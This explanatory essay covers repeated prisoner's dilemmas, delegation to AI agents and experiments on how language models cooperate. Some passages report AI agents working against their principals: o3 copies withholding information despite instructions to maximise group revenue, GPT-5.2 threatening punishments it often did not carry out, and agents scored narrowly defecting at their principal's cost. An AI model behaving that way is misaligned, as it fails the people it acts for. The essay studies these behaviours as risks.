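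A principal has a reason to care about relative payoff if the counterpart is also a market competitor. Let w be the amount the principal loses when the counterpart gains 1. If one of the two manufacturers turns each extra €1,000 into price cuts that take €200 of profit from the other, w is 0.2. The value of a round to the principal is then its own payoff minus w times the counterpart's. The payoffs T, R, P and S become 5, 3(1 − w), 1 − w and −5w, and the threshold for cooperating with grim trigger becomes

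δ ≥ (2 + 3w)/(4 + w).

| w | Lowest δ at which cooperation pays |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 |

If w is below 1, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma and patient agents can gain from cooperating. When w is 1, one side's gain is the other's loss, and mutual cooperation is worth no more to the principal than mutual defection. Competing for some of the same customers therefore does not by itself make a rival strategy the better choice. Two firms that deal every week, with a δ of about 0.99, could cooperate profitably even at w = 0.9.

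A principal that cares about relative payoff has more to gain from extortion, but a counterpart with the same concern is less likely to accept it. If w is 0.5 for both sides, the counterpart values conceding to the factor-3 extortioner at 1.91 − 0.5 × 3.73, or about 0.05 a round. Mutual defection is worth 0.5, so the counterpart does better by refusing. People may be less able to resist extortion when a contest rewards toughness directly. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports that extortioners resisted attempts to discipline them when being more competitive earned a bonus.

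Selection in a small population has a similar effect. If an agent survives by earning more than the average of the other N − 1 agents, lowering another agent's payoff by one point improves its position relative to that average by 1/(N − 1) points. This makes w effectively 1 in a population of two and 0.01 in a population of 101, which is why extortion can persist in very small populations but not in large ones.

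### How tit-for-tat gives way to defection

A strategy is *evolutionarily stable* if selection removes any rare newcomer. The resident strategy must earn more against itself than the newcomer earns against the resident. If those payoffs are equal, the resident must earn more against the newcomer than the newcomer earns against itself. Tit-for-tat fails this test when there are no errors, because always-cooperate earns the same as tit-for-tat against either strategy.

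Boyd and Lorberbaum proved in 1987 that no pure strategy (one that makes no random choices) is evolutionarily stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. García and van Veelen (2018) point out in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that for every Nash equilibrium, some sequence of newcomers can destabilise it. If any strategy can appear, populations keep moving between equilibria with different levels of cooperation.

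The best-known sequence starts with tit-for-tat. The table shows total payoffs for ten-round matches without errors.

| Strategy | Against tit-for-tat | Against always-cooperate | Against always-defect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| Always-cooperate | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Always-defect | 14 | 50 | 10 |

A lone defector in a tit-for-tat population earns 14 per match while everyone else earns about 30, so it disappears. A lone always-cooperate agent earns 30 like its neighbours, so selection favours neither strategy and the share of always-cooperate agents drifts up or down by chance. In a population of 100, a single always-cooperate newcomer has a 1% chance of eventually replacing everyone. As *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2015) explains, this drift lets defectors spread by exploiting the always-cooperate agents.

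With these payoffs, a defector earns more than the residents once always-cooperate agents make up more than 4/9 of the population. Longer matches hardly raise this limit, because for n rounds it is (n − 2)/(2n − 2), which is always below one half.

Defectors may still fail to take over. As they spread, the always-cooperate agents lose the most, and the defectors increasingly face tit-for-tat agents and each other. If tit-for-tat makes up more than 1/17 of the remaining population, it earns more than always-defect and recovers. Defection takes over completely only if drift has left very few tit-for-tat agents.

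### What slows or reverses the cycle

Drift can also displace always-defect. *Suspicious tit-for-tat* defects in the first round and then copies its counterpart, so among defectors it earns the same as they do. If it becomes common by chance, ordinary tit-for-tat can spread, because the two take turns defecting when they meet and earn 25 each over ten rounds, while two suspicious agents earn only 10 each. Hilbe and colleagues find that extortioners can help cooperation recover in the same way. Extortioners earn as much as always-defect in a population of defectors, and once they have replaced it, win-stay, lose-shift can take over if the population is large enough.

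*Evolution of cooperation in a particular case* (2015) recounts an influential simulation with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. It started with 99 random strategies that responded only to the counterpart's last move, plus one near-tit-for-tat strategy. Strategies close to always-defect did best at first. The near-tit-for-tat strategy then gained ground, but much later a more generous version replaced all the others. This version forgave about a third of defections, which is the limit for generous tit-for-tat at these payoffs.

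A small, steady supply of defectors slows the drift towards always-cooperate, because retaliating against them earns more than continuing to cooperate. If 1% of counterparts always defect, tit-for-tat earns on average 0.09 points more per ten-round match than always-cooperate. This is only 0.3% of the usual 30 points, so individual users would probably not notice it, and chance could easily outweigh it in a small population.

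Errors can provide stronger protection if the resident strategy exploits partners that don't retaliate. When errors are rare, win-stay, lose-shift spends about half of a long match defecting against an always-cooperate partner. It averages 4 a round, while its partner averages 1.5. Two win-stay, lose-shift agents earn nearly 3 each. Always-cooperate newcomers therefore earn much less than the residents, and selection removes them. But win-stay, lose-shift remains vulnerable to defectors.

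CAPRI protects itself against both exploitation and displacement. If a CAPRI agent defects by mistake and its counterpart doesn't retaliate, the CAPRI agent cooperates once and then defects until another error interrupts it. In Murase and Baek's simulations, which varied the population size, the error rate and the benefit of cooperation, CAPRI displaced other strategies under a wide range of conditions. But it does so partly by exploiting agents that would have cooperated with it indefinitely.

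A firm can prevent drift in its own agent without exploiting anyone. It can test each new version against a simulated counterpart that defects, and reject any version that keeps cooperating. This test shows whether the agent still retaliates, which records of dealings with cooperative counterparts won't show.

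## What changes when the player acts for someone else?

An agent can follow a policy that its principal fixed in advance, even when abandoning it would bring a gain. This can leave the principal better off than deciding each move as it comes, provided the counterpart can see the policy and knows it would be hard to change. But acting through an agent also makes retaliation more likely to miss the principal, and people tend to offer worse terms to a player they believe is an AI.

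### Fixing the policy in advance

In the contract for exactly ten Mondays, backward induction leads both firms to shade every delivery and earn 10 each. Suppose the first firm instead hands its side of the contract to an agent that plays tit-for-tat in all ten weeks. The first firm shows the second the agent's code and cannot change it before the contract ends. The second firm does best by honouring the deal for nine weeks and shading the last delivery, which earns it 9 × 3 + 5 = 32. The first firm earns 9 × 3 + 0 = 27, which is 17 more than it would without the fixed policy.

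Tit-for-tat is not always the agent's best reply in this contract. The first firm would gain most by dropping it in week 9, when shading both remaining deliveries would bring in 6 thousand euros (5 + 1) instead of 3 thousand (3 + 0). If the first firm could freely change its agent, the second firm would expect it to do so, and cooperation would unravel as before. A deposit of more than 3 thousand euros, which the first firm forfeits if it changes the agent, would make the change unprofitable.

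Kreps and colleagues showed that a slight suspicion that a player can only play tit-for-tat supports cooperation in long matches. When the second firm knows this for certain, cooperation can be profitable even in a match of ten rounds. But the second firm earns 32 without committing to anything, so each firm would prefer the other to commit.

Tit-for-tat is a few lines of code that anyone can read, but a language model's policy is much harder to infer from its instructions, which its owner can usually rewrite in a minute. A firm that wants others to rely on such an agent would probably need an outside party to run it, keep its version fixed and hold the deposit.

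### When commitment makes agents more aggressive

Economists analyzed such commitments for managers long before AI agents existed. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, Fershtman and Judd (1987) study two competing owners who care only about profit. Each owner first decides how much their manager's pay depends on profit and how much on sales revenue. The managers see both contracts and then choose how much to produce.

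Suppose the market price in euros is 100 minus the total number of units produced, and each unit costs 40 to make. A manager whose pay depends 70% on profit and 30% on sales counts only 70% of costs, so a unit seems to cost 28. That manager produces more than one who maximises profit. The formulas of Fershtman and Judd give these results:

| Firm A rewards | Firm B rewards | A's output | B's output | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
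| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Profit | Profit | 20 | 20 | 60 | 400 | 400 |
| 70% profit, 30% sales | Profit | 28 | 16 | 56 | 448 | 256 |
| 70% profit, 30% sales | 70% profit, 30% sales | 24 | 24 | 52 | 288 | 288 |

Firm A gains from rewarding sales because B's manager sees that A will produce more and cuts B's output from 20 to 16. If A kept the sales bonus secret, B would still produce 20. A's manager would produce 26, and A would earn 364, less than the 400 it could have earned without the bonus.

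Each owner earns more by rewarding their manager for sales, whatever the other owner does, but both earn less when both do this than when neither does. The owners therefore face their own prisoner's dilemma when they choose their managers' goals. Two firms that instruct AI agents to win market share could face the same problem.

The result depends on what the managers control. Fershtman and Judd find that if the firms sell somewhat different products and compete on price, owners want to discourage sales. A manager known to charge high prices encourages the rival to raise prices too, so commitment weakens competition.

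*Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) shows that a richer set of contracts can make any *Pareto-optimal* outcome the only equilibrium of a game between delegates, if everyone knows the contracts. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody can gain without someone else losing, as with mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

*Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* finds that these contracts keep their strategic value in a quantity-setting game even if owners can openly renegotiate them before the contracts become common knowledge. One possible result is the highest joint profit, which in the example above would mean that each firm produces 15 units and earns 450 at a price of 70.

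### Whether retaliation reaches the principal

Conditional cooperation deters an agent's defections only if the principal suffers for them later. Four things have to hold:

- The counterpart recognises the agent or its principal when they meet again.
- Records of their dealings survive from one session to the next.
- The penalty falls on the principal.
- The principal cannot cheaply return under a new name.

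They don't have to hold every time. Suppose the counterpart plays grim trigger, and each defection has a chance r of setting off retaliation that reaches the principal. Otherwise the counterpart carries on as if nothing had happened. Defecting gains the principal 2 now and, with probability r, costs it 2 in every later round. Cooperation therefore pays if 2rδ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, or

r ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

For cooperation to be worthwhile, retaliation has to reach the principal at least two thirds of the time at δ = 0.6, one time in nine at δ = 0.9, and about one time in a hundred at δ = 0.99. But if each of the four conditions holds only half the time, independently of the others, r is 1/16, or about 6%. Cooperation is then still worthwhile at δ = 0.99 but not at δ = 0.9.

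A large company's purchasing agent can meet all four conditions fairly easily. According to *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, agents made by Pactum negotiate with human vendors on behalf of Walmart and close deals in days instead of weeks or months. A vendor who feels cheated knows that the buyer was Walmart, can keep a record of the deal, and can ask for a higher price next time. Walmart can't easily return under a different identity. The same would be true if a human buyer had negotiated the deal, so the deterrent to cheating comes from Walmart's name and permanence and depends little on the software.

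Agents that act for private individuals are a harder case. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) names OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Google's Gemini Agent Mode as products that can act for a user without asking for approval at each step. Suppose someone uses such an agent to sell second-hand goods online. The buyer recognises the seller by the account, not by the model behind it. The account's owner has something to lose if it has five years of reviews, but not if they opened it that morning for free.

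An agent that starts every session without memory cannot retaliate for defection in an earlier one. A counterpart that realises this can defect at the end of each session and still get cooperation in the next. The principal can fix this by keeping a record of each counterpart's conduct outside the model and giving it to the agent at the start of each session. When the principal upgrades to a new model, it should give the new model the record too, since the business relationship may last much longer than any one version of the agent.

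The penalty can also fall on the wrong client, because a counterpart that recognises only the software may retaliate against whichever of the supplier's clients it meets next. If there are ten equally active clients, the one whose agent defected bears that penalty one time in ten, which is slightly too rare to deter that client at δ = 0.9. The other nine have a reason to want agents that identify their principals.

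Defection is harder to deter when new names are easy to get, because counterparts have to treat honest newcomers and returning defectors alike. Suppose the counterpart defects against every new name for the first two weeks, and the newcomer does the same. A principal that shades a delivery and returns under a new name gains 2, then loses 2 in each of the next two weeks. It loses overall if δ is above about 0.62, but every honest newcomer also loses almost 4 points. A refundable deposit would deter returning defectors too, and honest firms would lose much less because they would get it back.

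### When the agent and its principal look ahead differently

The relevant δ is the principal's, but the agent may act on a different one. Suppose a manufacturer scores its purchasing agent on the gain from a single delivery, and defecting raises that score from 3 to 5. If the counterpart plays grim trigger and the manufacturer's δ is 0.9, the relationship is worth 30 to the manufacturer if the agent keeps cooperating and 14 if it defects now. Defecting therefore adds 2 points to the agent's score but reduces the relationship's value to the manufacturer by 16.

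A longer task only partly solves the problem. An agent scored on a ten-week contract has reason to cooperate early on but also to skimp on the last delivery, even if the manufacturer hopes to renew the contract for years. The score should therefore include the state in which the agent leaves the relationship. At δ = 0.9, the weeks after the current one are worth 27 to the manufacturer if cooperation continues and 9 if it has broken down. Deducting the full difference of 18 for a breakdown would give the agent the manufacturer's own incentives, though any deduction above 2 would stop it from defecting. Because the counterpart reacts only later, the manufacturer might have to wait until the next contract to finish scoring the previous one.

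The opposite mismatch arises when a firm is about to leave a market but its agent acts as if the relationship will continue. In the final week, the agent honours the deal and earns 3, when shading the deal would have earned 5. A firm that cares only about its own payoff would want to tell the agent about the exit. But if the counterpart also learns the date, it can reason backwards from it. The firm may then earn more with an agent that visibly ignores the date, as in the ten-week contract, where tit-for-tat earned 27 instead of 10.

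### What people do when they act through agents

Principals may also give an agent a different policy from the one they would follow themselves. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019), in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, tested this with a dilemma about self-driving cars. Participants chose whether to run the air conditioning for their own comfort or turn it off to save energy, which benefited everyone. Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* reports that people were more likely to turn it off when they programmed the car in advance than when they drove it themselves, regardless of how selfish they considered themselves.

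In five experiments with 1,225 volunteers in all, De Melo and colleagues found that people cooperated more when they programmed a machine in advance. They attribute this to short-term rewards being less prominent in people's minds during programming. The U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making* reports that the result surprised them because earlier work on human intermediaries had led them to expect more selfishness. According to Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition*, the later experiments showed that people adjusted their programs to how their counterparts had behaved, and that the effect also appeared in an abstract dilemma without cars. *The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation* also found more cooperation among people who programmed a vehicle in advance.

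*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) studied groups of six over ten rounds. Each person started with 40 units of money and contributed 0, 2 or 4 in every round. If the group's contributions reached 120, everyone kept what they had left. If not, everyone had a 90% chance of losing it. If each member gives 2 a round, the group reaches the target exactly and each keeps 20. Someone who gives nothing keeps all 40 if the others still reach the target.

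Some participants made these decisions themselves. Others chose one of five ready-made agents at the start, or set the rules for their own, and then only watched. In a fourth condition, three people played alongside three agents.

| Who made the decisions | Groups | Reached the target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 12 | 66.7% |
| Ready-made agents | 15 | 87% |
| Agents that participants configured | 8 | 87.5% |
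| Three people and three agents | 16 | 68.8% |

These groups are too few to establish whether delegation helps. In total, 20 of the 23 delegating groups succeeded, compared with 8 of the 12 that played directly. If delegation made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would appear about 16% of the time.

The principals also don't share the group's gain equally. Payoffs varied more between participants in all three conditions with agents than without them, so some people's agents paid for others' savings. Among the agents that participants configured, 41% were "compensators", which contribute more when the rest of the group contributes less. Only about 10% were reciprocal. A compensator makes sense when one missing contribution could cost everyone their money, but in a repeated prisoner's dilemma it would reward the partners that tit-for-tat punishes. Most participants said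 they would rather play for themselves next time.

Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, interpret such results as an effect of commitment. A person who has handed over the decisions cannot give in to temptation halfway through or react angrily to someone else's low contribution. The effect may not require giving up all control, since people who were allowed to revise their agents kept aiming for the target and seemed less affected by a bad first round than people playing directly.

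Delegation doesn't always make principals behave better. Han and colleagues also describe experiments in which it made dishonesty more likely, and people preferred agents that would cheat without being explicitly told to. In several earlier studies of negotiation and trading that Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite, participants designed agents that were more like the selfish players of game theory than like people bargaining in person. A purchasing agent's task is closer to the ones in those studies than to the air-conditioning dilemma.

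In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the delegate was a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 243 participants traded coloured chips in groups of three over nine turns. Each person privately valued the colours differently, so a good trade could benefit both sides, and a bonus depended on how much value they gained. Everyone played three games: one with an adviser that suggested moves, one with a coach that commented on the player's own plan, and one with a delegate that could take the turn, in which case the player could not veto its choice.

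In an earlier study with the same game, groups of people without AI achieved 53.7% of the maximum possible gain. Access to the delegate raised this by an estimated 8.4 percentage points, while the adviser and the coach made no clear difference. The evidence for this increase is suggestive at best, because the p-value of 0.033 rises to 0.10 after correction for testing three kinds of assistance. Participants often changed or ignored the adviser's suggestions, which Zhu and colleagues see as the main reason it helped less. Even so, 44% of participants preferred the adviser for future games, and only 19% preferred the delegate.

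Part of the gain went to the other players. Trades that people proposed without help created 3.11 units of value on average in games with delegates, compared with about 2.7 in the other two kinds of game. This is good for the group, but a principal who pays for the agent would want to know how much of the benefit goes to them. The estimated gain per participant was positive but too uncertain to rule out zero.

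### How people treat a player labelled as AI

Zhu and colleagues hid whether a move came from a person or the AI from the other players. When people know or think they know, the principal may get less. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri measured this in an online game with 2,234 people in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026). Groups of three had up to two minutes to divide 12 points, which lost value over time. Any two players could agree on a split and leave the third with nothing. The same three people played ten rounds, and one randomly chosen round determined each person's bonus.

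Each player saw the label "Human" or "AI" on the other two but did not know their own. In fact, every player was human, so any average difference between the labels came from how others responded to them. These are the results in groups with both labels:

| | Labelled Human | Labelled AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average earnings per round | £0.879 | £0.725 |
| Share of rounds in which the final agreement included the player | 88.2% | 83.5% |
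| Average earnings when included | £0.996 | £0.873 |

Players labelled AI earned about 18% less. Godazgar and colleagues attribute 71% of the gap to worse terms and the rest to exclusion. When a player labelled Human faced one opponent of each kind, their opening offers already differed, with 3.3 points for the opponent labelled Human and 2.4 for the one labelled AI. Players labelled AI, who didn't know their own label, made a similar distinction.

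Ten rounds with the same partners did little to shrink the gap. This is only weak evidence against the idea that a good record will soon overcome prejudice, because players who didn't know they were labelled as AI had no reason to try to disprove what others expected of an AI. Real agents may also bargain differently from people. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports that language-model agents closed the usual gap in cooperation by acting fairly, but not by acting selfishly or altruistically. People's repeated games with GPT-5.2 in *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) are closer to the situation of a real agent building a record.

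The failure of altruism fits some experiments that Han and colleagues describe, in which people expected AI partners to be as cooperative as humans and were keen to exploit them. Han and colleagues warn that exploitation may become normal if rules require AI systems to cooperate with every user. People have less reason to try to exploit an agent that visibly retaliates.

Reminding people that the agent acts for someone might also help. In an experiment with 1,198 participants, *Social Preferences Towards Humans And Machines* found that people were considerably more generous and reciprocal towards a machine if they knew that a human would receive its earnings. When they only decided how much money to give the machine, telling them that a human would receive it almost doubled their willingness to share compared with giving them no information, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human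 Development's *Social Preferences Towards Machines and Humans*.

Godazgar and colleagues did not find this benefit in bargaining. They told some groups that the AI players might be autonomous agents and others that some players might have delegated their decisions to an AI. The gap was £0.160 a round with the first description and £0.148 with the second. That difference could easily be due to chance, although the data don't quite rule out a small effect. The wording may have been too vague, since it didn't say that a particular person would lose money. People may also feel less obliged to be generous when competing for shares than when giving money away.

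A principal can benefit from reciprocity only if counterparts recognise whose agent they are dealing with, and those counterparts will often learn at the same time that the agent is an AI. If the 18% penalty carried over to real negotiations, an AI agent would have to secure about 21% more than a person, before the penalty, for its principal to break even. The delegates in the chip-trading game raised their groups' gains by about 16%, but the other players didn't know when they were dealing with an AI.

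## How do language-model agents play repeated dilemmas?

Recent language models usually cooperate with partners that cooperate, and stop cooperating with partners that exploit them. They respond less reliably to the chance of another round, and two models can behave in opposite ways given the same prompt. Much of the evidence is fragile, because the wording of the prompt or the treatment of missing answers can change the results considerably.

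### The usual experiment

The experimenter writes a prompt that explains the two moves and their payoffs, usually gives some idea of how long the match will last, and lists what happened in earlier rounds. The model replies with a move. A program then works out the payoffs, adds the round to the history and sends an updated prompt. The model doesn't change between rounds, so it can respond to its counterpart's earlier moves only through that history.

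A model's opponent can be another model, a person or a fixed program such as tit-for-tat. Fixed programs make models easier to compare because each model faces the same rule. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) uses fixed opponents and shows the model only the ten most recent rounds. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) calls the moves "blue" and "yellow" and leaves the game unnamed, so that the labels don't suggest which move is cooperative. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) describes the payoffs in sentences because earlier work found that results depend more on formatting when payoffs are shown in tables.

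An overall cooperation rate can mislead. A tit-for-tat agent that meets only defectors will look uncooperative, for example. Researchers therefore often calculate how often the model cooperates after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Three familiar strategies would give these figures:

| Previous round | Tit-for-tat | Generous tit-for-tat (g = 1/3) | Win-stay, lose-shift |
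| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both cooperated | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| It cooperated, the counterpart defected | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| It defected, the counterpart cooperated | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Both defected | 0% | 33% | 100% |

The figures identify a strategy only if all four outcomes occur often enough. If both sides cooperate throughout, only the first row has data, and the three strategies look the same.

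### Early results and newer models

In the first experiments, models were cooperative but rigid. *Playing Against the Machine* recounts several of these experiments. Kasberger and colleagues (2023) had two GPT-3.5 agents play each other, and the agents cooperated at high rates almost regardless of the chance of another round or the reward for cooperating. *Nicer than humans* (Fontana and colleagues) was among several studies that found models more cooperative than people. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata and colleagues) found that GPT-4 tended not to forgive even one defection. An agent like that could end a profitable relationship over one late shipment.

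*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) tested three newer models, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2. They cooperated 91% of the time with generous counterparts and 18% of the time with extortionate ones. The counterpart's strategy affected Claude most and GPT-5.2 least, but all three cooperated more with generous counterparts than with extortionate ones. Unlike the learner in Press and Dyson's simulation, they did not end up cooperating fully with an extortioner.

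The models also played a "harmony game", in which cooperation is the better move whatever the counterpart does. All three cooperated in every round, while older models without step-by-step reasoning did not. This suggests that the newer models understood the payoffs and that their refusal to cooperate with extortioners was not just confusion. In the dilemma itself, the three differed in the last round, when defection can no longer bring retaliation.

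### Do models respond to the chance of another round?

Zheng and colleagues ran Dal Bó's experiment on six models. On average, the models' rate of cooperation did not change when another round was more likely, but individual models differed widely. The table gives the percentage of cooperative moves, with Dal Bó's human participants in the last row.

| Player | One round, stated as such | Random end, δ = 0 | Random end, δ = 1/2 | Random end, δ = 3/4 |
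| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 | 38 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Claude 3.7 | 25 | 63 | 65 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 31 | 48 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13 | 3 | 23 | 14 |
| o1 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| People | 10 | 9 | 27 | 38 |

With payoffs of 100, 65, 35 and 10, cooperation can be an equilibrium at δ = 3/4 but not at δ = 1/2, and the break-even share at δ = 3/4 is about 31%. A player who follows the theory should therefore be more willing to cooperate in the last column than in the one before it. People were, but no model's cooperation rate rose by more than one percentage point, and the rates for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 fell by about 12 and 9 points. The models' average at δ = 3/4 matches the human average only because two Claude models that cooperate a lot offset two others that almost never do.

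The first two columns describe the same game, since a match with no chance of a second round lasts exactly one round. Yet the models cooperated 16% of the time on average when told there was one round, and 33% when told the continuation probability was zero. Zheng and colleagues suggest that models react to language about the future even when the stated probability makes it irrelevant.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a more varied pattern, from tournaments in which the match had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round. Google's Gemini became harsher as further rounds became less likely. After it had cooperated and its counterpart had defected, it cooperated in the next round 3.4% of the time when the chance of ending was 10%, and 1.7% when it was 25%. After it had defected against a cooperator, it returned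 to cooperation 20% and 13% of the time, respectively. When the chance of ending was 75%, it defected in every round.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, permanent defection is the right choice in that last case, because δ is only 0.25. The change between the first two cases is harder to justify, because cooperation is an equilibrium at both δ = 0.9 and δ = 0.75. An agent that keeps defecting against a cooperator four times out of five will lose many partners worth keeping.

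OpenAI's model became more forgiving when the chance of the match ending after each round rose from 10% to 25%. In theory, it should have become less forgiving, because at the same payoffs the share of defections that generous tit-for-tat can safely forgive falls from about 26% to 11%. A principal therefore can't assume that an agent will take the expected length of a relationship into account just because the prompt states it. Running the same match with the continuation probability δ at 0.3 and at 0.9 would show whether the agent's play changes in the right direction.

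### Does stronger reasoning make models less cooperative?

*Reasoning models* are language models trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. Several studies report that they cooperate less than other models. Whether this is a fault depends on the game, because the most profitable move differs between a single round, a group project and a long relationship.

When Zheng and colleagues told the models that there was only one round, the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated, whereas GPT-4o cooperated 22% of the time. Not cooperating is the correct choice if the aim is to earn as much as possible in a single round.

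In a *public goods game*, each member of a group decides how much to pay into a common pot, which grows and is then shared equally. Suppose four agents each have €10 and the pot grows by 60%. If everyone pays in everything, each ends up with €16. But each euro an agent pays in returns only 40 cents to that agent, so it earns more in any one round by keeping the money. Repetition encourages cooperation less here than between two players, because an agent that stops contributing to punish one free-rider also hurts everyone else.

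*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models were more likely than traditional models to free-ride in repeated games where players could pay to punish others. Because of the possible punishment, free-riding was not necessarily the most profitable choice. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, give the contribution rates in this experiment as 69% to 94% for traditional models and 27% to 63% for the reasoning models o1 and o3 and their variants. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) also found that reasoning models cooperated less than their non-reasoning counterparts from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o, but all-GPT-4o groups earned more than all-o1 groups.

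Low cooperation is most likely to cost the principal money when the same two players meet repeatedly. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, at δ = 3/4, players earned 65 each per round when both cooperated and 35 each when both defected. Yet o1 cooperated only 4% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 1%. Claude 3.7 also used extended reasoning but cooperated 66% of the time, so reasoning alone doesn't explain the low rates. The later reasoning models in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* cooperated readily with generous partners. Stronger reasoning therefore doesn't rule out cooperation between two players, but newer models may not be more cooperative in general, because the experiments used different prompts and opponents.

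Agents sometimes fail to cooperate even when they have no incentive to hold back. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, put ten copies of a model in a group where each needed information that others held. Agents lost nothing by sending information, and the instructions told them all to maximise the group's revenue. Groups of o3 completed only 17% as many tasks as they would have with perfect play, compared with 50% for the weaker o3-mini and 79% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across eight models, general capability didn't predict performance.

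Yadav and colleagues then automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request truthfully, o3 reached 95% of perfect play. When software made all the requests and o3 answered them, it reached only 15%. So o3 could do the tasks but often withheld information it had no reason to keep. A small bonus for sharing improved the results of models with this problem. For a firm whose agents work together, this is a different risk from defection in a dilemma, because the agents gain nothing by withholding information.

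### People playing against GPT-5.2

Most experiments so far have models play each other or fixed programs. In *Playing Against the Machine*, 234 people at two British universities each played seven matches for money. GPT-5.2 played 180 of the participants, who knew it was an AI, and the other 54 played each other. The payoffs were 37, 30, 17 and 0, with a 0.8 chance of another round. These values give a grim-trigger threshold of 0.35 and a break-even share of about 27%, so conditions favoured cooperation.

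| Partner | Chat | People's own cooperation | Rounds in which both cooperated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | None | 49% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before the first round | 84% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 85% | 83% |
| Another person | Before every round | About 77% | 69% |

A single conversation before the match accounted for almost all the difference in cooperation. Without chat, GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least 98% of matches, but people did so in only 50% to 65%. An estimated 40% of people defected throughout. They would have earned more by cooperating, because GPT-5.2 played much like tit-for-tat. Against tit-for-tat, a permanent defector gets 37 + 4 × 17 = 105 points in a five-round match, and a cooperator gets 150. At the experiment's rate of 8 pence a point, the defector earns £3.60 less.

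A principal represented by the AI would lose even more from such a match, earning 68 points instead of 150. Letting an agent talk before the first round could therefore be an easy way to raise its principal's earnings. The matches without chat took place in Birmingham and the AI matches with chat in Lancaster, so the two groups of students may have differed, but probably not enough to explain a gap of 35 percentage points.

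The experiment found no sign that people who could chat cooperated less with an AI than with a person. They cooperated about 8 points more with GPT-5.2, although the difference was no longer statistically clear in the last three matches. In the bargaining experiment by Godazgar and colleagues, players labelled as AI earned 18% less. But those players were competing over a fixed sum and couldn't introduce themselves, whereas both sides in the chat experiment could gain from cooperating.

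People also seemed to reciprocate less strictly with the AI. Among those who could chat before every round, an estimated 40% played tit-for-tat with another person and none did with GPT-5.2. Unconditional cooperation rose from 15% with a person to 40% with the AI, though the increase was not quite statistically significant. These estimates are weak evidence about what people would do if an AI took advantage of them, because only 16% of rounds in these AI matches came after a defection. Cooperation broke down in about 120 of the 378 matches, and the person defected first in all but about six.

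GPT-5.2 kept some of GPT-4's severity. Without chat, it almost always retaliated, for 2.4 rounds on average, and in about 60% of cases or more it continued until the match ended. People retaliated less often and for fewer rounds. With chat before every round, GPT-5.2 often didn't carry out its threats to punish. Players carried out such threats in only half of the 108 cases in which the other side had defected. *Playing Against the Machine* describes this as bluffing by the participants, but its counts imply that people made only about 14 such threats in these matches, so nearly all of the 108 must have come from GPT-5.2. An agent that threatens and then relents may repair cooperation sooner, but a counterpart that plays against it many times could learn to ignore the threats.

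### Can reasoning agents find an equilibrium without special training?

Kang proves that agents that reason in the following way will eventually settle close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Each agent keeps a list of strategies its counterpart might be using, with a probability for each, and raises the probability of those that predict the counterpart's moves well. In each round, it draws one strategy at random according to these probabilities and chooses the plan that would earn the most against it over the rest of the match.

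The loss from drawing a single strategy shrinks as the agent learns. Kang shows that if payoffs run from 0 to 1, the agent's expected average payoff falls short of the best available by at most one minus the sum of the squared probabilities it assigns to its counterpart's possible strategies. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that its counterpart plays tit-for-tat and a 10% chance that it always defects. The limit is then 1 − 0.81 − 0.01 = 0.18, or 0.9 points a round when payoffs run from 0 to 5. At 99% and 1%, the limit is about 0.1 points a round.

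The proof assumes that each agent's list includes the strategy its counterpart is using. It also assumes that the agent can eventually identify that strategy from play, or at least narrow the list to strategies that call for the same reply. Everyone must see every move without error, which rules out the misread deliveries that cause problems for tit-for-tat. An extension covers agents that don't know their payoffs in advance and must learn them from noisy results.

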